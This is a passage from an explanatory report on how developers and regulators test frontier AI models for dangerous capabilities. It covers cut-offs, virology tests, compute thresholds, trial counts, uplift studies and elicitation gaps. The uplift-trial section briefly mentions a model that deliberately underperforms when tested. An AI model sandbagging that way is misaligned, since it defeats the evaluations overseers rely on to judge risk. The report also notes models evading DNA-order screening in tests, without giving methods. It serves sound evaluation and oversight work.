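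One reason to set the cut-off before the test is that nobody yet knows whose release it will delay. Once the scores are known, a company can nearly always find a respectable reason why a score just over the line should not count. In the two-curve model from the previous section, a test with the cut-off at the midpoint of 0.75 misses 23% of the models past the threshold. If the company explains away every score that exceeds the cut-off by half a standard deviation or less, the real cut-off is 1.25 and the test misses 40%, although the published miss rate would still be 23%.

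A written cut-off also makes close results harder to ignore. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it used 0.80 as the score above which it would call the capability notable on two long virology tasks. The model scored 0.802 and 0.872. The 0.002 gap could easily be chance, but without the cut-off the company could have described the lower score as borderline or mentioned no cut-off at all.

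The drawback of fixing the number early is that people choose it when they know least about how models will behave on the test. A badly chosen cut-off will then consistently produce wrong results. The developer needs some way to revise it, and most of the arguments about single indicators start there.

### Easy tests and hard tests

A task is necessary for a dangerous ability if every model with that ability can do it. It is sufficient if only models with that ability can do it. Real tasks are rarely exactly one or the other, but easy tasks tend to be closer to necessary and hard, realistic ones closer to sufficient.

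The table compares two invented tests, assuming that 10% of the tested models are past the threshold. The easy test appears twice, once when most models below the threshold are weak and again after they have improved.

| | Easy test, weak models | Easy test, stronger models | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models past the threshold that pass | 98% | 98% | 60% |
| Models below the threshold that pass | 10% | 90% | 1% |
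| Share of alarms that are right | 52% | 11% | 87% |
| Share of clearances that are wrong | 0.2% | 2.2% | 4.3% |

Failing the easy test is good evidence of safety in both columns, which makes it a rule-out test. Passing it becomes weaker evidence that a model is past the threshold as models improve. With the stronger models, a pass raises that probability only from 10% to 11%, so nearly nine in ten alarms are false. Only about 9% of these models fail the test, so it clears very few of them.

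The industry relied on rule-out tests for years. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reports the view of Lawrence Chan of METR that companies implicitly used low scores to justify releases. A model that can't do well on a biology quiz is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biological tests of eight AI developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They regard poor scores on the usual question sets as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but consider high scores highly ambiguous.

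The hard test's alarms are credible, but it misses 40% of the models past the threshold. Some of those models may have become dangerous by a route that the test doesn't cover. Irregular points out that attackers can usually carry out a threat with any of several combinations of abilities, and that a model with just one of those combinations poses the risk. In its example of autonomous attacks on large corporate networks, a model that can only write convincing fraudulent emails poses no such threat, but one that can also move through a network and exploit flaws at a basic level is very different. Even a very realistic test of whether models can discover unknown flaws might clear that second model.

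Easy tests can fail in this way too, because failing a task rules out a danger only if every route to that danger requires the task. Anthropic's first weapons threshold covers chemical as well as biological weapons. A model that knew no virology would look safe on a virology test but could still help someone make a nerve agent. Anthropic did no dedicated chemical weapons red-teaming (testers deliberately trying to get dangerous help from the model) for Opus 5 and relied on monitoring and classifiers that block the most serious chemical content.

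Hard tests also take money and skilled people. In its main chemical and biological evaluation of Opus 5, Anthropic ran only automated tests, leaving out expert red-teaming and uplift trials, because it judged that the model did not advance beyond its earlier Claude Mythos 5. It also ran a small, more realistic experiment in which models planned a 24-hour protein-design campaign with a budget of $10,000. They had to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in the first of two attempts and none in the other.

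The two models had scored about the same on the automated tests, so the experiment revealed a difference that those tests had missed. But Anthropic used the experiment to support its conclusion that Opus 5 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. Part of its reasoning was that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5, which the company had also placed below that threshold. Failing a hard task is evidence that a model is below the threshold only if a model above it would probably have succeeded, and three attempts in total are too few to show much about either model.

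### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known biological indicator, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), follows the steps from threat to cut-off fairly closely. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. The threat is someone with basic scientific training who tries to make a dangerous virus. A likely bottleneck is the practical knowledge that virologists learn in the lab and seldom write down, and the VCT serves as a proxy for that knowledge.

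SecureBio (2026) describes the Virology Capabilities Test as 322 questions, some with images, mainly about virology laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The questions cover methods that could serve both medicine and weapons, but exclude general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. Expert virologists, who could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialities, scored 22.1% on average, according to Ho and Berg. Anthropic uses this human baseline as its threshold for notable capability.

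| | VCT score | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Expert average | 22.1% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | 52% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | Anthropic |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Small differences in the table mean little, because the testers worked separately and Anthropic reports the best score among several versions of Opus 5. But every model scored more than twice the expert average. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 outscored every individual expert who had taken the test, so a cut-off at the level of the best expert would also have triggered an alarm.

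Yet Anthropic says it is difficult to tell with full confidence whether a model has reached its first weapons threshold. That threshold concerns how much a model helps people with basic training, while the VCT measures how well the model answers questions written by experts. A novice may not notice what has gone wrong, may describe it badly or may be unable to carry out good advice.

Ho and Berg discuss two objections from people who doubt that language models add much biological risk. One is that some laboratory skill is physical and comes only with practice. The other is that making a virus requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. They find neither objection decisive, because expert virologists do not seem to rate physical skill as much more important than the other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. Still, a written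 test measures neither physical skill nor laboratory access, so even a perfect score would not show whether either obstacle would stop someone from making a virus.

Moving the cut-off would not solve the problem. A cut-off of 50% would clear Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 and flag the other four models, whereas 22% flags all six. But nobody knows which of the six are past the threshold, so there is no evidence that 50% separates safe models from dangerous ones any better than 22%, which is the expert average and so at least has a meaning outside the test.

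Anthropic's other indicators for this threshold also gave conflicting results. Opus 5 passed the marks on both long virology tasks, but not on a test of whether it could design DNA that gets past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. It evaded at least one screening method for 7 of 10 viruses, but the lower of two levels of concern required all 10. Anthropic is not confident that differences on this test would carry over to real attempts. Similarly, SecureBio found that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards reliably evaded one commercial screening program, but by a method that a criminal would find inconvenient to use.

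Anthropic resolves the doubt by treating Opus 5 as though it had reached the threshold and applying the corresponding protections. It did the same with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when it said that it could no longer clearly rule out the danger. Ho and Berg thought that decision largely justified, even though they found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. These judgments are consistent under the cost rule of the previous section, by which even a small probability of danger justifies protections when misses are much worse than false alarms. The VCT was adequate for this purpose because its results ruled out poor virology knowledge as a reason to clear the models, although they could not show that the models were dangerous.

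### When models outgrow a test

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that the scores no longer separate them. Transformer gives GPQA and LAB-Bench as examples of how quickly this can happen. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a search engine, came out in 2023, and models reached human level within a year. LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on the LAB-Bench questions about fixing errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access.

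A cut-off can stop being useful long before its test is saturated. The best VCT score in the table above is only 59%, so the test can still rank models, but the 22% cut-off no longer separates them.

Testers respond by adding harder tests. Alongside the VCT, SecureBio now uses World-Class Bio, a set of 96 questions that require written answers and draw on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it, about nine points more than GPT-5.5, and outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. The harder questions make progress measurable again, but a cut-off at expert level would still flag the newest models without showing whether they are dangerous. SecureBio also gives models longer tasks, such as designing proteins with specialised software, though refusals make some results hard to interpret.

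On the more charitable of two readings, developers are replacing these tests because they are poor measures of danger. A necessary task was never supposed to prove that a model is dangerous, so once nearly every model can do it, continuing to raise the alarm would only produce false alarms. Anthropic described its sequence-design test for the novel-weapons threshold as "necessary but insufficient", and Opus 5 passed the lower of the two marks on it. Treating that pass as proof would have claimed more than the test could show.

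The less charitable view is that developers accept a test while models fail it and call it inadequate as soon as one passes. If every pass leads only to a harder test, no result can cross the threshold, and the written cut-off has no effect. The revisions also tend to make the threshold harder to reach. Companies have much more reason to look for faults in a test that delays their product than in one that clears it.

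When a company replaces a test, its conduct before the new one is ready is a good way to tell whether it is improving the test or relaxing its standard. At the first weapons threshold, Anthropic kept its protections in place while the question remained open. It can therefore improve its biological tests without a laxer standard applying in the meantime, so the charge that it is relaxing its standard is weak.

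The charge has more force for automated AI research. Anthropic says that recent models have exceeded the highest human baselines on many of its automated research tasks, and that it no longer relies on those tasks for its decisions. It judged that Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold, mainly because staff who used the model every day, especially senior staff, did not find it close to replacing them. It also saw no sustained AI-driven doubling in the pace of progress. The critic thezvi objects in *Claude Opus 5* that the autonomy tests are "fully saturated" and that the company now decides on "vibes".

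Anthropic reasonably argues that months of real work are better evidence than short, tidy tasks. But it published only part of its measurements of research pace, and outsiders can't reproduce its staff's impressions. Dropping the saturated tests may have reduced false alarms, but it also removed a cut-off that other people could check.

Anthropic took more care with a smaller change to the measures for the sequence-design test. It found that two new measures, including the median quality of a model's designs, distinguished recent models better than the old measures did. It reported the new measures but kept the existing cut-offs on the old ones, so the change could not turn a pass into a fail. Anthropic set no cut-offs for the new measures, so they will be useful for a later decision only if it sets them before it sees the scores of the model it is judging.

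Developers can also stop trying to prove that a model is incapable. Chan expects safety arguments to shift towards whether safeguards would stop a capable model from causing harm. Testers would then measure how often the safeguards fail, and exactly where the capability cut-off sits would matter less. Anthropic makes a similar argument about thresholds for which it already has safeguards in place. This is reasonable as long as the safeguards work, but failing to detect a weakness in them then becomes the more dangerous kind of miss.

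### Training compute

Training compute is the easiest indicator to obtain because developers can estimate it before training begins, without testing the model. The rough formula is 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and training one with 400 billion parameters on the same data takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵.

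The smaller model would fall just below the European Union's line of 10²⁵. The larger one would be above it, but below the line of 10²⁶ in California and New York. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, says legislators favor compute because it is easy to count and hard to fake. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the European line has high-impact capabilities, meaning that they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its developer must notify the authorities within two weeks.

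Under California's SB 53, a model above the compute threshold is a frontier model. Some duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, has the same compute threshold and revenue test.

Rijo cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ operations, from 12 developers, by June 2025. Far fewer exceed 10²⁶. Each model that reaches a cut-off counts as an alarm, but nobody can say how many of these alarms were false.

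The earliest model in the count is GPT-4, from March 2023, while Anthropic first found in 2025 that it could not rule out that a model had reached its earlier biological weapons threshold. If models approached that level only then, the European cut-off had been producing false alarms about this danger for roughly two years. That may be acceptable for a first filter. A cut-off at 10²⁶ would avoid many of those alarms but cause more misses.

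Both cut-offs could miss some dangerous systems. Ho and Berg mention specialised biological design tools, such as AlphaFold 3 and ESM3, which may increase the worst possible harm more than language models do. Such tools can be useful without the enormous training runs of general-purpose models, and the European rule applies only to general-purpose models. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which gives it some of the larger model's ability with much less compute.

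The revenue test can leave out a company with a very capable model and few customers. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists design choices that California still faces in putting SB 53 into practice, including which companies the rules should cover.

Newer training methods have weakened the link between compute and ability. When developers spent nearly all their compute on teaching models to predict text, total compute was a fair guide to a model's ability. Many developers now add reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and adjusts according to how well it did. A modest amount of this training can greatly improve a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software, so two models trained with the same total compute can differ widely in that skill. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its compute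 threshold, which stops developers from leaving them out, but it still gives every operation the same weight, however much it improves the model.

Training compute doesn't include the computation done when a model is used. A user can give the same model longer to reason, or run it many times and keep the best answer. If the user can recognise a correct answer, ten attempts help as much as they help the attacker in the earlier example. A cut-off on training compute therefore gives the same result whether the model answers in seconds or works on a problem for a day.

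Some definitions compare models with one another instead of using compute. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes general-purpose models that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. These definitions still work when training methods change, but they would exclude a dangerous model once its rivals had moved far enough ahead, even though it could do just as much harm as before. They would also include the best models even if no model were dangerous.

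## How many trials a clean result needs

A developer that has chosen an indicator and a cut-off still has to decide how many times to run the test. With too few attempts, a dangerous model can pass by luck. If a model succeeds at a task in 10% of its attempts, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The chance of 29 failures in a row is 4.7%.

Statisticians would treat the decision to clear a model as a one-sided test. The developer sets a limit on the success rate, assumes the model is at or above it, and rejects that assumption only if it would make the results improbable (by convention, less than 5% likely). This puts the burden of proof on showing safety, unlike a test that starts by assuming no effect.

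### The rule of three

Suppose a model succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance of *n* failures and no successes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest success rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, to one decimal place. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A hundred clean trials therefore bound the success rate at about 3%, and a thousand at about 0.3%. The approximation slightly overstates the bound for small tests, giving 30% for ten trials when the exact figure is 26%. Kaur traces the rule to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand about studies in which no patient suffers a side effect.

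This 5% is the miss rate for a model exactly at the limit, not the share of clearances that are wrong.

The same arithmetic applies to any count of zero. In November 2025, Anthropic asked 18 of its technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.5 could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job, and none thought so. If the 18 had been a random sample, up to 15% of comparable staff might still have thought it could. But Anthropic recruited mainly from the 30 heaviest users of its programming tool, and colleagues who talk to each other don't form their opinions independently.

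The limit should depend on how often an attacker can try. If an attacker gets ten attempts and the developer wants to keep the chance of any success to 10%, the limit for each attempt is about 1%, and clearing the model takes 285 clean trials. For the same 10% target, the testers need about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker, however many attempts the attacker gets. That is feasible for short questions that a computer marks, but rarely for a simulated network attack that takes days.

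### Tests that allow a few successes

A rule that allows no successes can often flag safe models. Suppose the limit on the success rate is 10% and a model's true rate is 2%. The model has a 44% chance of succeeding at least once in 29 trials, which would cause a false alarm. A longer test can allow a few successes and still give the same protection against dangerous models.

| Trials | Successes allowed | Chance of clearing a model at 10% | Chance of clearing a model at 5% | Chance of clearing a model at 2% |
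|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% | 77% |
| 76 | 3 | 4.7% | 47% | 93% |

The last two columns show the test's power, which here means its chance of clearing a model that is under the limit. A model at 5% is under the limit, but the test clears it less than half the time even with 76 trials.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) presents exact tests of this kind with their power curves and applies them to published data. By these tests, several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability were underpowered at the thresholds implied by their accompanying policy claims. Such a finding may still be true, but the data can't establish it. For example, twenty clean attempts rule out success rates above 14% but can't support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

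Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a sequential test, in which testers check the evidence after every trial and stop once it is strong enough. They report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

For example, suppose the dangerous success rate is 10% and the acceptable rate is 2%. The testers keep a running likelihood ratio for the dangerous rate against the acceptable one, starting at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.90/0.98, or 0.918, and each success multiplies it by 0.10/0.02, or 5. The testers clear the model if the ratio falls to 1/20 and raise the alarm if it rises to 10. With these limits, 36 straight failures clear the model, while two successes in the first 12 trials raise the alarm. A model that succeeds 2% of the time needs a little over 50 trials on average, compared with 76 in the fixed test with similar error rates.

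Stopping early without such a rule makes misses more likely. If testers run batches of 29 trials until one has no successes, a model that succeeds in 10% of trials has a 21% chance of passing within five batches, although its chance of passing any single batch is below 5%. The same risk arises, less visibly, when a team blames a success on a software fault and starts again.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that auditors often examine only 10 to 50 cases, and decide midway which cases to look at and when to stop. Their method stays valid under both kinds of choice. Methods of this type measure evidence as the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the gambler's stake ever grows 20-fold is at most one in 20, no matter when the gambler stops.

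Zhou and colleagues test two opposing hypotheses at once by betting against each. One is that the system has no failure modes, and strong evidence against it means the system fails the audit. The other is that the auditor will find a failure mode, and strong evidence against that means the system passes. If there isn't strong evidence against either, the audit is inconclusive, a result that a single cut-off doesn't allow. They tried this on a language-model pipeline that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes, and found that the pipeline was not robust.

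### Scores close to the cut-off

Many indicators have cut-offs well above zero, and small tests give noisy results for these too. Suppose a test has 20 tasks, the alarm goes off at a score of 50%, and a model's true success rate on tasks of this kind is 60%. About 13% of the time, the model will solve nine or fewer tasks and fail to set off the alarm. A model with a true rate of 40% will set it off 24% of the time. With 100 tasks, the first model fails to set off the alarm less than 2% of the time.

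A developer can allow for this noise by clearing a model only if its score would be improbable for a model at the cut-off. To be cleared, a model would have to solve no more than five of 20 tasks (25%), or no more than 41 of 100. A small test therefore needs a much lower passing score than a large one to give the same protection. A model that scores between the passing score and 50% is neither flagged nor cleared.

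Anthropic had such a result with Claude Opus 4.5. The company had decided that a score below 0.6 on one suite of AI research tasks would let it confidently rule out that a model had reached the automated-research threshold it then used. The model scored 0.604. Chance could produce a gap of 0.004 on a suite of any realistic size, so the score was no more informative than 0.596 would have been. Anthropic had said in advance that a score above 0.6 would call for closer scrutiny, and it concluded that the model had not reached the capability threshold partly based on the staff survey.

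### What a clean result is worth

The 5% convention takes no account of how bad a miss would be or how likely the model was to be dangerous in the first place. Kaur builds both into the number of trials. The method compares two possible rates of harmful output, an unsafe rate *p*ᵤ and an acceptable rate *p*ₛ. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

[(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

The cost rule described earlier sets how small the ratio must be. If a miss is *L* times as bad as a false alarm and the odds before testing that the model is unsafe are *O*, the ratio must be no more than 1/(*LO*). Solving for *n* gives

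*n* ≥ ln(*LO*) / ln[(1 − *p*ₛ) / (1 − *p*ᵤ)]

In the table, a miss counts as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and the acceptable rate is set at half the unsafe rate. The figures for even odds are Kaur's, and those for odds of 1 to 9 follow from the same formula.

| Unsafe rate | Clean trials needed at even odds | Clean trials needed at odds of 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 915 | 478 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | 4,813 |
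| 0.01% | 92,097 | 48,156 |

Checking for a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials, while a much more favourable starting assumption about the model only cuts the number roughly in half. A developer that is too optimistic about its model will run too few trials, but a mistake about how rare the dangerous behaviour is would matter more. Kaur treats 100,000 trials as the practical limit, so the lowest rate testers could check under this standard is close to 0.01%.

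Kaur applied the same reasoning to eight public test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts each. On AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, a model with a 1% harm rate would get a clean result only 0.5% of the time, but a model with a 0.1% rate would get one 59% of the time. Kaur concludes that such benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The harm rates are assumed because published estimates for frontier models are sparse.

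A model at 0.5%, the acceptable rate in this comparison, would get through 915 trials without a harmful output only about 1% of the time. Kaur's figure is a correct measure of how much a clean record would prove, but testers who required one would reject almost every model at that rate. If they instead counted each harmful output against the model and continued testing, one such output would cancel the evidence from about 138 clean trials. Clearing a model at 0.5% would then take about 3,000 trials on average.

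For some capabilities, a better comparison is with a model that can't do the task at all. The acceptable model's success rate is then zero instead of half the unsafe rate, and for an unsafe rate of 1%, 459 clean trials are enough instead of 915. Developers should therefore say what they mean by an acceptable model, since this choice changes the number of trials about as much as the prior odds do.

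A single harmful output can be evidence for either the higher or the lower rate, depending on the rates being compared. If the higher rate is 1%, a model at that rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 trials, so seeing one is evidence for the lower rate. If it is 0.1% instead, one harmful output is evidence for the higher rate, and stronger evidence than a clean result would be for the lower one. Kaur treats whether a model can do something at all as a separate question, which one reproducible success nearly settles.

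Skilled testers can get by with far fewer trials. Suppose an expert team would get the dangerous result from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, and three independent failed campaigns are stronger evidence than 915 clean prompts. If the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, it would take 12 failed campaigns to outweigh those prompts, because the two success rates are so close. Kaur chose these rates for illustration. To measure the success rate on unsafe models, a developer has to try the team on a reference model known to have the ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the team's success rate on them. Even that rate would overstate the team's chance of success against a model that deliberately underperforms when tested.

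### Repeated runs and separate tasks

These calculations assume independent trials. Repeated runs of the same task are rarely independent trials of the capability, because they share whatever makes that task easy or hard for the model.

In an extreme case, a model always succeeds at 10% of the tasks in some field and always fails at the rest, so its average success rate is 10%. If testers give it 30 different tasks, it fails them all 4% of the time. If they choose one task and run it 30 times, it fails every run 90% of the time. With three tasks run ten times each, it fails every run 73% of the time. All three tests have 30 trials, so the rule of three gives the same upper bound of about 10% for each.

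Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 20 tasks, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 200 runs give about as much information as 36 independent ones. Running every task 100 times would raise the effective sample size only to about 40. Once each task has had several runs, it is usually better to spend the money on writing new tasks than on more runs.

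Prompts written from a common template have the same problem. In one of Kaur's examples, groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 reduce the effective sample to 29% of the nominal one. At that rate, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate for a count of zero and recommends modeling the correlation directly. A series of a hundred messages from an expert, each based on the last reply, also counts as one trial.

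Published results often leave out what a reader would need to make the correction. As an example, Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than responses. Users receive single responses, and readers can't calculate the rate per response from the published figures. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found exact counts of both events and trials for only one harm rate.

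Repeated runs are still useful because they show how reliably a model can do a particular task. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 45 difficult software problems, with a cut-off of 50% on the average of ten runs. The model solved 21, or 47%. Ten runs make the score fairly precise for those 45 problems. But Anthropic was using them to represent the work of a junior engineer, and with only 45 problems, the interval for the success rate on similar work could be as wide as about 33% to 61%, with the cut-off well inside it.

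Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), for the US standards agency NIST, use a statistical model that separates these sources of variation and estimates how difficult each question is. On real and simulated benchmark data, it gave similar scores to simpler methods but estimated the uncertainty more efficiently, provided that its assumptions were right. HiBayES, a related method from the UK's AI Security Institute, combines information across related tasks and is designed for evaluations that may have fewer than 20 data points. With so little data, however, the result depends heavily on the assumption that the tasks are related, and no method can recover information about a kind of task that nobody tested.

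### Trials with people

Human uplift trials more directly measure the capability that a weapons threshold concerns, but each participant provides only one data point and may need days or weeks to produce it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants worked in a laboratory for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

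Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and with about 75 people per group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Given the completion rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the models doubled novices' odds of success, and a 73% chance if the models tripled them.

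*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) sets a stricter standard of at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. If that effect is a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a study would need about 440 people per group by the usual approximation, almost six times as many as in the trial.

Researchers can also get more information from each participant. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helped at all. They also split four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group did better on 21 of them. These results suggest a modest benefit that the count of finishers was too coarse to show. But the researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people finished, and reaching a later step is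 less dangerous than completing the work.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends an equivalence test instead of a report of "no significant difference". The test checks whether the data rule out effects beyond a limit fixed in advance. The combined estimate would pass if the limit were a tripling of the success rate on a typical task, but fail if it were a doubling. Even a pass would apply only to models from mid-2025 and to novices with four hours of training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

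Anthropic's trials show the same difficulty at a cut-off the company had set for itself. It asked experts with doctorates to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, with or without a model, and the consulting firm Deloitte designed the marking scheme. Anthropic registered in advance that it would see an important signal of increasing capability if the average score was more than twice the control group's, or if there were fewer than 4.5 critical failures on average, out of a possible 18.

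| | Average score with the model | Ratio to control group | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Opus 4.5 was just short of the first mark and clearly short of the second. But the ratios are hard to compare, because participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial, and the extra time also helped the control group. Dividing the published scores by the ratios gives control scores of about 0.34 in the Opus 4.5 trial and 0.27 in the Opus 4 trial. The gain from having the model was therefore about 0.33 points with Opus 4.5 and 0.22 with Opus 4. That is an increase of nearly half, though the ratios differ only slightly. A ratio is also a poor measure when controls do well, since nobody can double a score above 0.5 on a scale that ends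 at 1.

Anthropic's written account of these trials gives no interval or group sizes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that an earlier trial, in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, used groups of 8 to 10. If the virus trial had ten people per group and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 (both invented figures), the 95% interval around 1.97 would run from about 1.4 to 2.7. With an interval that wide, the result could come from a model clearly above the mark or from one well below it.

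Anthropic calls its thresholds highly conservative, because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol and because being able to write a protocol may be weak evidence of being able to carry it out. These are reasons to doubt that a ratio of 2 means danger, but they don't make an observed ratio of 1.97 evidence that the true ratio is below 2. With the same invented spread of scores, a trial that observed 1.97 would need nearly 3,000 people per group to rule out a doubling. If the true ratio were 1.5, a trial with about 22 people per group would have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling.

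## Test conditions that hide or inflate a capability

More trials reduce errors due to chance, but they can't correct a test that measures the wrong level of ability, and they can make a wrong result more likely. Suppose the limit is a 10% success rate, and a model would succeed in 15% of attempts with an attacker's tools but succeeds in only 2% with the testers' poorer tools. A test with 29 trials and no successes allowed clears this dangerous model 56% of the time. The longer test from the previous section, with 76 trials and up to three successes allowed, clears it 93% of the time, because the extra trials give a more precise estimate of the 2% rate.

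### Weak tools and short budgets

The elicitation gap, the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with better prompts, tools or training, can be very large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data beyond the memory set aside for it. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and lets it work in steps. The model exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them in several. With any threshold between 5% and 71%, the model would have fallen below it in the first test and above it in the second.

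*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR finding that, on certain tasks, changing the elicitation method made much more difference than changing the model version. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* compares the possible gains from elicitation to those from 5 to 20 times more training compute. If that comparison holds, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the European Union's threshold, could perform like one trained at or above that threshold.

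In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores improve when models have more computing time. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model made five attempts at every task under each of two conditions. The model could submit new answers in both, but in one it was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other it was told only that the system had saved its answer. The computing budget for each attempt covers all the tokens the model read or wrote.

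| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the experiment | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
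| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The margins of error on the two large gains are almost as big as the gains, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Still, the effect clearly depends on the task. On HealthBench, a budget 625 times the usual one made almost no difference, so testers can't assume a small budget always hides ability.

McFadyen and colleagues also analysed earlier tests of ten models on 71 hacking exercises, with a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt. Here, by contrast, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit, so their scores are only a minimum for what an attacker with more money could achieve. Newer models also made better use of large budgets and solved harder tasks with them. Tests with a fixed budget may therefore most underestimate the newest models, which are the most likely to be near a threshold.

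Generous test conditions can also inflate a score. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any submitted answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it did not. Instant feedback is realistic for a hacker, who often finds out immediately whether an attack has worked. A novice trying to grow a virus may wait days for an ambiguous result, so a biology test with instant feedback would overstate how much the model helps.

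### Refusals and later improvements

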